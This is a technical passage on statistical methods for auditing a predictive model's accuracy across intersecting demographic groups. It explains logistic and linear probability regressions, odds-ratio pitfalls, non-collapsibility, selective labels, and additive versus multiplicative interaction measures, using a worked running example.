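The auditor must also choose the reference group. This choice changes the coefficients but not the accuracies the regression predicts. The table shows three versions of the audit regression for the running example.

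| Reference cell | Intercept | Sex | Group | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men in A | 2.197 | woman: −0.463 | B: −0.811 | −0.076 |
| Men in B | 1.386 | woman: −0.539 | A: +0.811 | +0.076 |
| Women in B | 0.847 | man: +0.539 | A: +0.887 | −0.076 |

For women in B, the first row gives log-odds of 0.847. The second gives 1.386 − 0.539 = 0.847, and the third has 0.847 as its intercept. All three imply an accuracy of 70%. But the coefficient for women differs between the first two rows, because the first compares women with men within A and the second compares them within B. The interaction also changes sign. Readers need to know the reference cell to interpret any of these numbers.

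Xin and colleagues use White people as the reference group, which they call standard practice. A large reference group makes statistical sense because uncertainty in its estimate affects every coefficient. If it had only 50 people, even a comparison with a group of thousands would be imprecise. But readers may take the reference group as the norm from which others deviate. Publishing the predicted accuracy of every cell avoids this.

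### Missing records and survey weights

Regression software usually drops any record with a missing value in one of the variables. This makes a group's accuracy look higher than it is if the model is less accurate for people with incomplete records. Suppose 1,000 of the 4,000 people in group B have incomplete records, and the model is right about 600 of them and about 2,400 of the other 3,000. Dropping the incomplete records raises B's measured accuracy from 75% to 80% and shrinks the gap with A from 12.5 points to 7.5.

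Incomplete records often come from different kinds of people than complete ones. *FairPrep* (2019) examined Adult, a standard dataset for predicting whether someone has a high income, in which 2,399 of 32,561 records have missing values. High earners made up 24% of the complete records but only 14% of the incomplete ones. Accuracy was higher on the incomplete records. The base rate may explain part of the difference, since guessing "low income" for everyone would be right for 86% of the incomplete records and 76% of the complete ones.

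One alternative is to keep these people and make "unknown" a category. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026) describes a company's audit of software that helps decide whether a health insurer will approve treatment in advance. The company fitted its logistic regressions with an "unknown" category and again without the incomplete records. Dropping those records barely changed the results for sex, age and socioeconomic status, but made the results for race more variable and less precise. Running both versions takes little extra work. The "unknown" coefficient means little, because the category may mix people who refused to answer with people whom nobody asked. An audit should at least report how many records each group lost.

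A test set can also have the wrong mix of people by design. Surveys often sample small groups more heavily, then weight each respondent by the number of people they represent. *Subgroup-aware suicide risk prediction via functionally adaptive interaction regularized regression* uses such weights when comparing a model's performance across groups. In the running example, B makes up 25% of the sample. If B were only 10% of the population, weighting would raise overall accuracy from 84.4% to 86.25%. If women made up 60% of B in the population, rather than half as in the sample, weighting would lower accuracy for B from 75% to 74%. Accuracy for women in B would remain 70%, as long as the survey sampled at random within that cell. Weights matter most for figures that average over several cells. They also usually widen the margins of error, which the auditor should calculate with software designed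 for surveys.

### Training data and unknown outcomes

The test cases must be ones the model did not see in training. A flexible model can memorize its training data, including the few examples from a small group, and then appear accurate for that group but fail on new members. Lett and colleagues repeatedly split their data at random, training on one half and testing on the other. One of their datasets contains 160,016 visits by 90,005 patients, and in data like this all of a patient's visits should go to the same side of the split.

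In many settings, the true answer is available only for some people. A bank learns whether an applicant repays a loan only if it lends them the money. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, studied 7,414 applications to an Australian bank, which funded 44.9% of them. If a model were right about 90% of the funded applicants and the auditor knew nothing about the rest, the model's accuracy across all applicants could be anywhere from 40% to 96%.

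Coston and colleagues simulated lending decisions and defaults based on the real data, so that they knew the outcome for every applicant, including those who were rejected. For all the models they tested, evaluations that included only funded applicants understated the gap in average predicted risk between applicants from disadvantaged regions and other applicants. The problem is worse when the bank uses the audited model to make its decisions. If it lends only to people the model predicts will repay, the auditor can see which of them defaulted but not which rejected applicants would have repaid.

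The auditor can estimate the missing outcomes with a second model. If this model gives a rejected applicant a 30% chance of default, and the audited model predicted default, the prediction counts as 0.3 correct. Coston and colleagues state the two assumptions behind such estimates, that funded and unfunded applicants with the same recorded information have the same chance of default, and that every type of applicant had some chance of getting a loan. The first assumption fails if loan officers acted on something they didn't record, such as an impression from an interview.

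*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes outcomes that exist but aren't observed from outcomes that never occur. An untested patient either has the disease or doesn't. A rejected applicant has no loan to repay, so a "correct" prediction can only mean one that matches what would have happened if the loan had been granted.

### Which intersections deserve testing

Himmelreich and colleagues sketch a European audit with 2,592 cells. If the 16,000 predictions in the running example were spread evenly over those cells, each would have about six.

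Kong presents the choice of groups as a dilemma. An auditor who keeps dividing groups ends up with individuals, since thirty two-valued attributes produce more than a billion cells, but any earlier stopping point looks arbitrary. Testing only legally protected attributes leaves out people the law doesn't yet protect, and discrimination law added sexual orientation and gender identity only recently. Limiting the test to groups with plenty of data leaves out people who may be scarce in the data because of the oppression at issue.

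One compromise is to test small groups but allow larger performance gaps for them. Himmelreich and colleagues criticize a method that multiplies each group's performance gap by its share of the population before comparing it with a tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.01, a group that makes up less than 1% of the population can never make the model fail, even if every prediction about its members is wrong. The method also gives developers a reason not to collect more data on small groups. Suppose accuracy is 15% for one group and 85% overall. If the group is 1% of the data, the weighted gap is 0.007 and the model passes. If the developer collects more data and the group's share rises to 20%, the weighted gap is 0.14 and the same model fails.

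Himmelreich and colleagues propose asking whether the model is accurate enough for every group, instead of equally accurate for all, with one minimum standard regardless of size. For a group of n people with measured accuracy m, they calculate the range

m ± 1.64 × √(m(1 − m)/n)

An "optimist" presumes the model is fair and rejects it only if the top of any group's range is below the minimum. A "pessimist" presumes it is unfair and accepts it only if the bottom of every group's range is above the minimum. For women in B, the range is 68% to 72%, so the two rarely disagree. For a cell of six people with four correct predictions, the range is roughly 35% to 98%, so the optimist would pass the model at almost any minimum, while the pessimist would fail it at any minimum above 35%. The optimist's test may give developers a reason not to collect data that could prove the model unfair, although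 in the researchers' experiments on public datasets both measures tended to improve with more data. The pessimist's test is safer where errors do serious harm, but few models could pass it with thousands of tiny cells. Reporting the range at least shows readers which groups have too little data for a precise estimate.

The auditor must still decide which intersections to list. In *Intersectionality as a Regulative Ideal*, Gasdaglis and Madva accept that the regress, in which any group can be divided further, is a problem for intersectionality as a general theory, but they propose treating intersectionality as an ideal that guides inquiry. On that view, an auditor can work from an incomplete list of groups and keep asking whether dividing them further would reveal something. Good reasons to divide further include a record of discrimination against people at a particular intersection, complaints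 from them, and a known way the model could fail them.

Kong's charge of arbitrariness applies most strongly to an audit that certifies a model as fair to everyone, and less to one whose report gives reasons for its choices and names the intersections it did not test. Those reasons should cover any cutoff for group size. Lett and colleagues considered only intersections with at least 0.1% of the population, which is about 22 visits in their smaller dataset but 160 in the larger one. This rule would exclude a group with 150 visits from the larger dataset, although 150 visits are enough to estimate an accuracy of around 80% to within about 6 percentage points. A minimum number of cases would be easier to defend than a minimum share, because precision depends on the number of cases.

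## Fitting the model and reading its coefficients

For the running example, the simplest audit regression has one term for sex and one for group:

log(p/(1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁ × woman + β₂ × B

This main-effects model leaves out the interaction term, so it assumes that the log-odds gap between women and men is the same in A as in B.

### Coding the attributes

A 0-or-1 variable such as "woman" or "B" is called an indicator. An attribute with k categories needs only k − 1 indicators. If the reference group also had one, the k indicators would always add up to 1 and duplicate the intercept, so many different sets of coefficients would fit equally well.

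An auditor could instead number the age bands 1, 2, 3 and so on, and treat age as a single numeric variable. This saves coefficients but assumes that each step up in age changes the log-odds by the same amount. That assumption doesn't hold in *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection* (2021), by Dooley, Goldstein and Dickerson. They ran about five million images, most of them degraded with blur, noise or simulated weather, through face detectors from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. They counted an error when a detector found a different number of faces in the degraded image than in the original. In one dataset with eight age bands, the odds ratio for an error, relative to children under three, was 0.898 at ages 3 to 7, 1.275 at 25 to 35, 1.185 at 36 to 45 and 1.313 at 60 and over. A single age coefficient would have shown the odds of an error rising steadily with age.

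### How the software finds the coefficients

Logistic regression chooses the coefficients that make the observed pattern of correct and incorrect predictions most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. For men in A alone, an assumed accuracy of p gives 5,400 correct and 600 incorrect predictions a probability proportional to p⁵⁴⁰⁰ × (1 − p)⁶⁰⁰. This is highest when p is 0.9, the observed accuracy. With a single two-valued attribute, the estimated coefficient is the log odds ratio in the sample (Kuha and Mills, 2017, *On Group Comparisons with Logistic Regression Models*). For sex alone, the odds are 6,500/1,500 for women and 7,000/1,000 for men, so the coefficient for women is −0.480.

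With both attributes, the model has three coefficients to describe four cells, so it can't match every cell exactly. Maximum likelihood makes the expected number of correct predictions equal the actual number for each sex and each group, such as 6,500 for women and 3,000 for B. Within those totals, the expected count for each cell differs from the actual one by about nine. The results are:

| Term | Coefficient | Standard error | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio |
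|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 2.214 | 0.038 | – | – |
| Woman | −0.491 | 0.045 | 0.61 | 0.56 to 0.67 |
| B | −0.855 | 0.046 | 0.43 | 0.39 to 0.47 |

The coefficients for women and B are slightly larger than the −0.463 and −0.811 in the model with an interaction. Without the interaction, each coefficient summarizes its gap across the whole dataset.

### Standard errors and tests

A standard error estimates how much a coefficient would vary between test sets of the same size from the same population. For a comparison of two cells, it is

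√(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)

where a and b are the correct and incorrect predictions in one cell, and c and d are those in the other. For women and men in A, this gives 0.056. The 900 and 600 incorrect predictions contribute 88% of the total under the square root, although they are only an eighth of the predictions. When a model is accurate, the precision of an audit depends mainly on how many errors the test set contains. The main-effects model also uses the data from B, which reduces the standard error for women to 0.045.

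The 95% confidence interval for a coefficient is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which gives −0.578 to −0.403 for women. Exponentiating its endpoints gives the interval for the odds ratio in the table. These intervals assume that the predictions are independent, so they are too narrow if many predictions concern the same person.

A Wald test divides the coefficient by its standard error. For "woman" the result is −10.9, far beyond the ±1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level. A likelihood-ratio test fits the model with and without the term and doubles the difference in log-likelihood. The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability of the observed data under each model. Dropping "woman" gives a value of 121.9, compared with a threshold of 3.84. The square of the Wald result is 119.8, so the two tests agree closely, as they usually do in large samples.

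The likelihood-ratio test can test all the indicators for an attribute at once, such as the seven for eight age bands, and its result doesn't depend on the choice of reference group. It also works when a category has no errors, where the Wald test becomes unreliable. Dooley and colleagues used unaltered images as the reference category, which had no errors by definition because each image served as its own ground truth. In one dataset, random noise caused errors in about 29% of images. The estimated odds ratio was 2.4 million, yet the Wald statistic was only 1.58, which is not significant. With no errors in the reference category, the best-fitting odds ratio is infinite, so the software stops at some huge number with a huge standard error.

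The same can happen in an audit of a small group. Suppose a model is right about 90% of the 6,000 people in the reference group and all 40 people in another. A Wald test would find no significant difference, but a likelihood-ratio test would give a p-value of 0.004. A very large coefficient with a very large standard error is a reason to check the counts.

### Converting coefficients into accuracy

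To find the fitted accuracy of a cell, the auditor adds up its coefficients and converts the resulting log-odds, x, into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

| Cell | Fitted log-odds | Fitted accuracy | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men in A | 2.214 | 90.1% | 90% |
| Women in A | 1.723 | 84.9% | 85% |
| Men in B | 1.359 | 79.6% | 80% |
| Women in B | 0.868 | 70.4% | 70% |

The coefficient for women is the same in both groups, but it corresponds to an accuracy gap of 5.3 percentage points in A and 9.1 points in B. The average marginal effect combines these gaps into one number. To calculate it, the auditor predicts accuracy for every person in the test set, first as a man and then as a woman, leaving their group unchanged, and averages the differences. Three quarters of the people are in A and a quarter in B, so the effect is 0.75 × (−5.3) + 0.25 × (−9.1), or −6.25 points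 before rounding. The 95% confidence interval is about −7.4 to −5.1. For B compared with A, the average marginal effect is −12.5 points.

These figures equal the raw differences in accuracy between the sexes and between the groups, because A and B have the same share of women. If the shares differed, only the average marginal effect would compare people of the same sex.

Software can calculate a different quantity that is also called the average marginal effect. *Logistic Regression* (Mood, 2010) defines it as the slope of the probability curve, which is the coefficient multiplied by p(1 − p), averaged over everyone. This suits a continuous variable such as age, but not membership in group B, which can't change by a small amount. In the running example, the slope formula gives −10.9 points for B instead of −12.5. The auditor should tell the software that the variable is categorical.

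### Three common misreadings

Treating an odds ratio as a ratio of probabilities overstates the difference between groups. An odds ratio of 0.61 means that the model's odds of being correct are 39% lower for women. The fitted probability of being correct is 6% lower in A (84.9% compared with 90.1%) and 11% lower in B.

Odds ratios are easily misread as ratios of probabilities, as happened with a well-known medical study. In *The Effect of Race and Sex on Physicians' Recommendations for Cardiac Catheterization*, Schulman, Berlin and colleagues (1999) showed 720 physicians recorded interviews in which actors played patients with chest pain. The physicians then decided whether to refer each patient for catheterization, an invasive heart examination. The odds ratio for referral was 0.60 both for women compared with men and for Black patients compared with white patients. According to *Hidden*,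 a review of misleading research reporting, the *New York Times* and other outlets reported that Black and female patients were "40 percent less likely" to be referred. The referral rate was 84.7% for women and 90.6% for men, so women were about 7% less likely to be referred.

Critics cited in California Healthline's *Minority Health* added that physicians referred about nine in ten white men, Black men and white women, but eight in ten Black women. So the separate odds ratios for race and sex also suggested a disadvantage for white women and Black men that the rates did not show. Schulman and colleagues conceded that odds ratios had probably caused confusion.

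*Relative Measures of Association for Binary Outcomes* warns that even with careful wording, journalists and other readers will tend to interpret "2.7 times the odds" as "2.7 times as likely". This is another reason to publish the accuracies as well.

Some audits, including the one by Dooley and colleagues, code an error as 1 instead of a correct prediction. This reverses the sign of every coefficient and turns each odds ratio into its reciprocal, so the 0.61 for women becomes 1.63. The standard errors and p-values stay the same. A reader who assumes the wrong coding will mistake the group with the lowest accuracy for the one with the highest.

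Whether the model predicts errors or correctness also affects how misleading it is to read an odds ratio as a ratio of probabilities. The two ratios are close when the outcome is rare, below about 10% according to *Potential Misinterpretation of Treatment Effects Due to Use of Odds Ratios*, and errors are usually rarer than correct predictions. Dooley and colleagues illustrate their method with invented error rates of 12% for people with grey eyes and 23% for people with brown eyes. They calculate an odds ratio of 2.14 and conclude that there would be roughly two errors for brown eyes for every one for grey. This is a fair approximation, since the ratio of the error rates is 1.92. In a model of correctness, the odds ratio would be 0.47, which a reader might take to mean "53% less likely to be correct". Accuracy would be only 12.5% lower, at 77% compared with 88%.

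The size of a gap can't be judged from the coefficient without the starting accuracy, because the same coefficient can represent a large or a negligible gap. The table applies the coefficient for women, −0.491, to different starting accuracies.

| Accuracy for men | Implied accuracy for women | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98.4% | 0.6 |
| 90% | 84.6% | 5.4 |
| 70% | 58.8% | 11.2 |
| 50% | 38.0% | 12.0 |

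To convert a coefficient roughly into percentage points, Mood suggests multiplying it by p(1 − p), where p is the overall probability. With the running example's overall accuracy of 84.4%, this gives 6.5 points for women, close to the average marginal effect of 6.25. The approximation is worse for larger coefficients, such as B's, where it gives 11.3 points instead of 12.5.

### Why odds ratios change when the auditor adds a variable

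With sex alone in the regression, the coefficient for women was −0.480. Adding group changed it to −0.491, even though groups A and B have the same share of women. Adding a variable uncorrelated with sex wouldn't change the coefficient for sex in linear regression, but it usually does in logistic regression because of a property called non-collapsibility.

The change can be much larger. Suppose each group's items in the test set are half easy and half hard.

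| Items | Accuracy in A | Accuracy in B | Gap in points | Odds ratio for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 90.5% | 4.5 | 0.50 |
| Hard | 50% | 33.3% | 16.7 | 0.50 |
| All | 72.5% | 61.9% | 10.6 | 0.62 |

The odds ratio is 0.50 for easy items and 0.50 for hard items, but 0.62 for all items together. Confounding can't explain the difference, because both groups have the same number of hard items, and chance can't explain it either, because it would remain with a billion predictions. In percentage points, the overall accuracy gap is the average of the gaps for easy and hard items, as most people would expect.

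The cause is the curved relationship between probabilities and odds, which means that applying an odds ratio to an average accuracy gives a different result from applying it to each accuracy and then averaging. An odds ratio of 0.50 turns an accuracy of p in A into 0.5p/(1 − 0.5p) in B. Applying this formula to A's overall accuracy of 72.5% gives 56.9%, but B's overall accuracy is 61.9%, the average of 90.5% and 33.3%.

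In *Making apples from oranges*, Daniel, Zhang and Farewell (2020) give an extreme example in which the odds ratio is 10 at every value of a third variable but about 1.6 overall. They point out that a model must have some curvature to keep every probability between 0 and 1.

Non-collapsibility alone can't create a gap between groups or reverse its direction. When the added variable is unrelated to group membership, and the odds ratio is the same at each of its values, leaving it out can only pull the overall odds ratio towards 1. If there is no gap at any value of the variable, the overall odds ratio is also 1.

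Non-collapsibility can still make a noticeable difference in a real audit. In the dataset where Dooley and colleagues recorded lighting, detectors made errors on 12.5% of images taken in dim light and 7.8% of those taken in bright light, which implies an odds ratio of 1.69. The odds ratio was 2.08 in the regression that also included the type of degradation, the detector and the person's demographics. Every image went through the same degradations and all three detectors, so those two variables were unrelated to lighting, but they strongly predicted errors. Non-collapsibility is therefore a likely reason for much of the increase, although demographic differences between the dim and bright images may have contributed.

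### Comparing coefficients across regressions and models

Auditors often fit one regression with only demographic variables and another with extra variables, then treat the change in a coefficient as the part of the gap that the extra variables explain. Mood argues that this is unsafe in logistic regression, because the scale of the coefficients also changes whenever a new variable helps predict the outcome, even if that variable is unrelated to group membership. In Mood's simulated data, adding a variable unrelated to the one already in the model raised the original coefficient from 0.63 to 1.01, while the average marginal effect barely moved, from 0.143 to 0.142.

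If a coefficient shrinks when the auditor adds a variable, Mood reasons that overlap must be the cause, because the change of scale makes coefficients larger. The overlap may be greater than the shrinkage suggests. An unchanged coefficient is ambiguous, because the two effects may have cancelled out.

Mood also warns against comparing coefficients between groups or samples. In this argument, the yes-or-no outcome reflects an unseen continuous variable, such as the enthusiasm behind a decision to join a protest. Logistic regression fixes the amount of unexplained variation in this variable, so coefficients from two samples are on different scales if the true amounts differ. Kuha and Mills reply that this matters only to researchers who want to study the unseen variable. Of the 100 articles citing Mood that they examined, 84 analyzed a yes-or-no outcome, and none explicitly distinguished it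 from an underlying continuous one.

Their reply suits an accuracy audit because the auditor wants to know whether predictions are correct, not whether some hidden tendency towards correctness differs. Kuha and Mills also regard non-collapsibility as a fact about averages, not an error. In one of their examples, the odds ratio is 2.00 for men, 2.00 for women and 1.86 for both together, and all three are correct but measure different things. Coefficients from regressions with different variables may likewise measure different things, so Mood's practical advice not to compare them as if they were equivalent still holds. For example, Abeliuk and colleagues give each survey question its own intercept, so their coefficients compare people answering the same question. Pooling the questions without separate intercepts would tend to bring the odds ratios closer to 1, even with identical predictions.

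The problem also affects comparisons between audited models. Suppose a second model is 72.5% accurate for A and 56.9% accurate for B on both easy and hard items. Its odds ratio for B is 0.50 on both, the same as the first model's. A regression that includes item difficulty would give both models the same coefficient for B, although B trails A by 10.6 points with the first model and 15.6 with the second.

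Average marginal effects would show this difference, but they depend on the mix of test cases. If 90% of the test cases were easy, the first model's gap would fall from 10.6 points to 5.7 without any change in the model. The comparison is fairest when both models are run on the same test cases, both regressions use the same variables, and the gaps are reported in percentage points.

### The linear alternative

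An auditor who wants results in percentage points can get them directly by fitting an ordinary linear regression to the correctness indicator:

p = β₀ + β₁ × woman + β₂ × B

This is called a linear probability model. In the running example, the intercept is 90.6%, and the coefficients are −6.25 points for women and −12.5 points for B. These coefficients equal the average marginal effects from the logistic regression. In Mood's simulations, the two methods gave the same or almost the same average effects whether the outcome occurred 50% or 98% of the time. Mood concludes that a linear model is entirely appropriate for someone who wants only the average effect, or its direction and significance, and calls the route through logistic regression "just a complicated detour".

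The linear model also suits an audit because readers can understand its coefficients without conversion, and because adding a variable unrelated to group membership doesn't change the group's coefficient. Chen, Martin and Wooldridge (2023) note in *Another Look at the Linear Probability Model and Nonlinear Index Models* that when the indicators assign each person to a single cell, the linear model reproduces the accuracy of every cell exactly.

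One technical objection is that the variance of the correctness indicator, p(1 − p), depends on the accuracy p. It is 0.09 for men in A and 0.21 for women in B, while the usual standard errors assume it is the same for everyone. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) therefore requires standard errors that allow for unequal variance, which most statistical software can calculate.

The more serious objection is that the straight-line form may be wrong. Suppose a speech recognizer handles commands correctly 99% of the time for men and 97% for women in quiet rooms, but 80% and 60% in noisy ones. With equal numbers of commands in each cell, a linear model with only main effects predicts an impossible 103.5% accuracy for men in quiet rooms. A linear model can also fit worse than a logistic one when all its predictions are possible. In the running example, observed accuracy in B is 70%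 for women and 80% for men. The linear model predicts 71.9% and 78.1%, while the logistic model predicts 70.4% and 79.6%.

Checking that all predictions lie between 0% and 100% does not show whether the linear model is good enough. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, it sometimes estimated average effects well when many predictions fell outside that range, and sometimes badly when most fell inside. They also compared methods on data about racial discrimination in mortgage lending, allowing the effect of race to vary with the other variables. The linear model gave a notably smaller estimate of the effect of race on approval than the logistic model and two other nonlinear methods, which gave similar estimates to one another. The linear estimate was only marginally significant, while the other three were significant at the 0.2% level.

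The linear model is a reasonable choice when the audit has a few categorical attributes and no cell has accuracy close to 100%. Logistic regression is safer when accuracy is close to 100% in some cells, or when the regression includes continuous variables such as age or income. Fitting both takes little time. If the two models' average gaps differ noticeably, the auditor should compare each model's fitted accuracies with the observed ones before deciding which to report.

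## Testing whether disadvantages compound at intersections

In the running example, the model is right about 90% of men in A, 85% of women in A, 80% of men in B and 70% of women in B. An auditor could make three different claims about the 70%:

- It is the lowest accuracy of any cell.
- It is lower than the accuracy for people with only one of the two attributes, namely women in A and men in B.
- It is lower than the separate gaps for women and for group B would predict if added together.

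Only a departure from the sum is an interaction. The four invented models below show how one claim can be true when another is false. The last column gives the departure in percentage points.

| Pattern | Men in A | Women in A | Men in B | Women in B | Women in B lowest? | Below both women in A and men in B? | Departure from the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps add up | 90% | 80% | 80% | 70% | Yes | Yes | 0 |
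| Gap only at the intersection | 90% | 90% | 90% | 70% | Yes | Yes | −20 |
| Gaps overlap | 90% | 70% | 70% | 65% | Yes | Yes | +15 |
| Gaps in opposite directions | 80% | 90% | 70% | 75% | No | No | −5 |

Where the gaps add up, being a woman and being in B each lower accuracy by 10 points. Accuracy is lowest for women in B, at 20 points down, but there is no additional gap at the intersection. Where the gaps overlap, each attribute alone lowers accuracy by 20 points, and the two together lower it by 25 instead of 40. In the model with gaps in opposite directions, accuracy is 10 points higher for women than for men in A, but only 5 points higher in B, so women in B get half the advantage that women in A have. Neither of the simpler comparisons would reveal this, because accuracy is even lower for men in B.

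### The regression with a product term

To measure the departure from the sum, the auditor adds the product term "woman × B" to the main-effects model. For the running example, the estimates are:

| Term | Coefficient | Standard error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept (β₀) | 2.197 | 0.043 | 2.113 to 2.282 |
| Woman (β₁) | −0.463 | 0.056 | −0.573 to −0.352 |
| B (β₂) | −0.811 | 0.071 | −0.949 to −0.673 |
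| Woman × B (β₃) | −0.076 | 0.093 | −0.259 to 0.106 |

As before, β₁ is the gap between women and men in A only. The gap in B is β₁ + β₃, or −0.539.

With a numeric variable, the main effect applies where that variable equals zero, which may be a value nobody has. Suppose an audit includes age in years, with a coefficient of −0.10 for women and −0.01 for the product of woman and age. The gap is −0.10 at age 0 and −0.60 at age 50. If the auditor subtracts 50 from every age before fitting the model, the coefficient for women becomes −0.60, and the predictions stay the same.

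The standard error of a sum of coefficients depends on their covariance, which measures how far their estimation errors move together:

Var(β₁ + β₃) = Var(β₁) + Var(β₃) + 2 × Cov(β₁, β₃)

The variance is the square of the standard error, and most software will print the covariances. The covariance here is −0.00316, which is negative because any error that raises β₁, the estimated gap for A, lowers β₃ by the same amount. The standard error of the sum is √(0.00316 + 0.00867 − 0.00632), or 0.074. Leaving out the covariance would give 0.109. The odds ratio for women compared with men in B is 0.58, with a 95% interval of 0.50 to 0.67. Refitting the model with B as the reference group gives the same result without the hand calculation.

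To compare women in B with men in A, the auditor adds all three coefficients, which gives −1.350 and an odds ratio of 0.26 (0.23 to 0.29).

A regression with a product term also needs both main effects. Without them, the coefficient for "woman × B" compares women in B with everyone else combined. In the running example, it would be −1.00 instead of −0.076, making an ordinary accuracy gap look like a large interaction.

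### Two measures of one interaction

The interaction coefficient of −0.076 is the difference between two gaps in log-odds. Its exponential, 0.93, is the odds ratio for women in B (0.58) divided by the odds ratio for women in A (0.63). As Norton, Wang and Ai (2004) point out in *Computing interaction effects and standard errors in logit and probit models*, this is a ratio of odds ratios, although researchers commonly report it as an odds ratio. The ratio's 95% interval, 0.77 to 1.11, includes 1, so the data are compatible with no interaction on this scale.

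The interaction contrast measures the same departure in percentage points. *Identification of an additive interaction using parameter regularization and model selection* defines it for disease risks, and the version for accuracy is

accuracy of women in B − accuracy of men in B − accuracy of women in A + accuracy of men in A

This gives 70 − 80 − 85 + 90 = −5 points. If the cells are independent, the standard error is the square root of the sum of p(1 − p)/n over the four cells, which is 1.49 points. The 95% interval is −7.9 to −2.1, and the p-value is below 0.001. The interaction coefficient has a p-value of 0.41. An auditor could report either strong evidence of an interaction or none from the same 16,000 predictions, depending on which of the two they test.

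The two results differ because they compare women in B with different predictions. Adding the gaps in percentage points predicts an accuracy of 75%, while adding them in log-odds predicts 71.6%. Their actual accuracy is 70%. Of the 5-point shortfall from the first prediction, 3.4 points come from the curve that links log-odds to accuracy and 1.6 from the interaction coefficient.

The two measures can even have opposite signs. Suppose a more accurate model has these results:

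| | Men | Women | Gap in points | Odds ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 98% | 96% | 2 | 0.49 |
| Group B | 90% | 84% | 6 | 0.58 |

The interaction contrast is −4 points because the gap between women and men is three times as large in B, but the interaction coefficient is +0.17 because the odds ratio is closer to 1 there. Adding the gaps in points predicts 88% accuracy for women in B, while adding them in log-odds predicts 81.5%. The two measures have opposite signs whenever the accuracy for women in B falls between those figures.

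An audit can easily find no interaction in log-odds even though accuracy at the intersection falls by more percentage points than the two attributes' separate effects combined. When accuracy is above 50% in every cell and both attributes lower it, an interaction coefficient of zero always produces a negative contrast, because the same fall in log-odds lowers accuracy by more percentage points when accuracy starts closer to 50%.

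### Arguments for each scale

Economists have argued for measuring interactions as changes in probability. Ai and Norton (2003), in *Interaction terms in logit and probit models*, showed that an interaction's effect on the probability can have the opposite sign to its coefficient, and that a significance test on the coefficient doesn't test that effect. Norton and colleagues report that 72 articles in 13 economics journals used interaction terms in nonlinear models between 1980 and 2000, and that none interpreted the coefficient correctly. This judgment assumes the articles were making claims about probabilities rather than odds.

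The effect on probability also varies with the other variables in the regression, so one interaction coefficient can't describe it for all items. With the main effects from the running example and an interaction coefficient of zero, the contrast is −3.4 points on items where the model is right about 90% of men in A. On harder items, where the model is right about only 40% of them, the contrast is +3.3 points.

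If the regression includes such variables, the auditor can estimate each person's probability of a correct prediction as if they belonged to each of the four cells in turn, calculate the contrast, and average it over the test set. The delta method gives the standard error by approximating how uncertainty in the coefficients carries over to this average. A linear probability model is simpler because the coefficient on its product term is already in percentage points. With only sex and group in the model, that coefficient is exactly −5 points.

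Epidemiologists prefer to measure interactions in absolute risk, which they call the additive scale, because it shows how many extra cases an interaction produces. They call ratio measures multiplicative, because adding log-odds means multiplying odds. *Moving from two- to multi-way interactions among binary risk factors* gives the example of two risk factors that together cause more hospitalizations than the sum of their separate effects, leaving health services with extra patients to treat. In an audit, the extra cases are wrong predictions. In the running example, the model makes 600 errors among the 2,000 women in B. Adding the gaps in percentage points would predict 500, so the interaction accounts for the other 100.

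Risk differences can also show where a remedy would help most. In the more accurate model above, closing the gap between women and men would correct 6 predictions per 100 women in group B and 2 per 100 in group A. An auditor who looked only at the odds ratios, 0.58 in group B and 0.49 in group A, might start with group A because its ratio is further from 1.

Whitcomb and Naimi (2023) find that recent epidemiological work favors the additive scale, partly because of its value for disease prevention. *Choosing Statistical Models to Assess Biological Interaction as a Departure from Additivity* (Thompson and Zhao, 2020) quotes the 2007 STROBE guideline for reporting observational studies as describing a consensus that absolute risks are more appropriate for public health and clinical decisions. It also cites VanderWeele and Knol (2014), whose tutorial on interaction warns against relying only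 on multiplicative measures.

Log-odds have other advantages besides never adding up to an impossible accuracy. A contrast in points can come from the cut-off between correct and incorrect rather than from anything specific to the intersection. Rahul and colleagues illustrate this with questionnaire answers. Suppose a person's underlying score is 2.2 and scores above 2.5 round up to 3. If each of two attributes adds 0.2, either one alone gives 2.4, which still rounds to 2, but both give 2.6, which rounds to 3. The underlying effects add, but the recorded answers contain an interaction. The same can happen with a correctness indicator if small disadvantages add up until a prediction becomes wrong. The log-odds scale can remove this kind of interaction if its curve suits the underlying scores.

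Log-odds also work when the auditor has sampled errors more heavily than correct predictions, for example by collecting every complaint about a wrong answer and a small random sample of right ones. Accuracies in that sample wouldn't reflect the model's actual accuracy, but odds ratios and their ratios would remain valid if errors had the same chance of being sampled in every group, and so did correct predictions. Case-control studies use the same logic, which Whitcomb and Naimi suggest may partly explain why multiplicative interaction became so common.

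Karaca-Mandic, Norton and Dowd (2012), in *Interaction Terms in Nonlinear Models*, distinguish the scale of estimation from the scale of interest. An auditor can fit the model in log-odds and still report results in percentage points. The test of β₃ shows whether the product term improves the fit, while the contrast shows how much the gap differs between groups. They also describe an intermediate measure, which the economist Patrick Puhani proposed for studies that compare treated and control groups before and after a treatment. It counts only the change in probability that the product term adds, which in the running example is the 1.6 points between 71.6% and 70%.

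For most accuracy audits, the main result should be the contrast in percentage points, because percentage points measure how often people receive wrong predictions. The auditor should report the interaction coefficient beside it to show whether the contrast is more than a consequence of the logistic curve's shape. The auditor should also choose the main scale before seeing the results. Otherwise, they could pick whichever scale gives the answer they want, since the running example shows an interaction in percentage points but not in log-odds.

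### Attributes with several categories

To model the interaction between two attributes with k and m categories, a regression needs (k − 1) × (m − 1) product terms. With eight age bands and four ethnic groups, that is 21 terms. If the auditor tested each term at the 5% level, about one would be significant by chance even if there were no interactions. The individual coefficients also depend on the reference groups, so changing those groups could make different terms significant.

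A joint likelihood-ratio test of all 21 product terms avoids both problems. If there are no interactions, the test statistic exceeds 32.7 only 5% of the time. The running example has one product term, and its statistic is 0.67, below the 5% threshold of 3.84.

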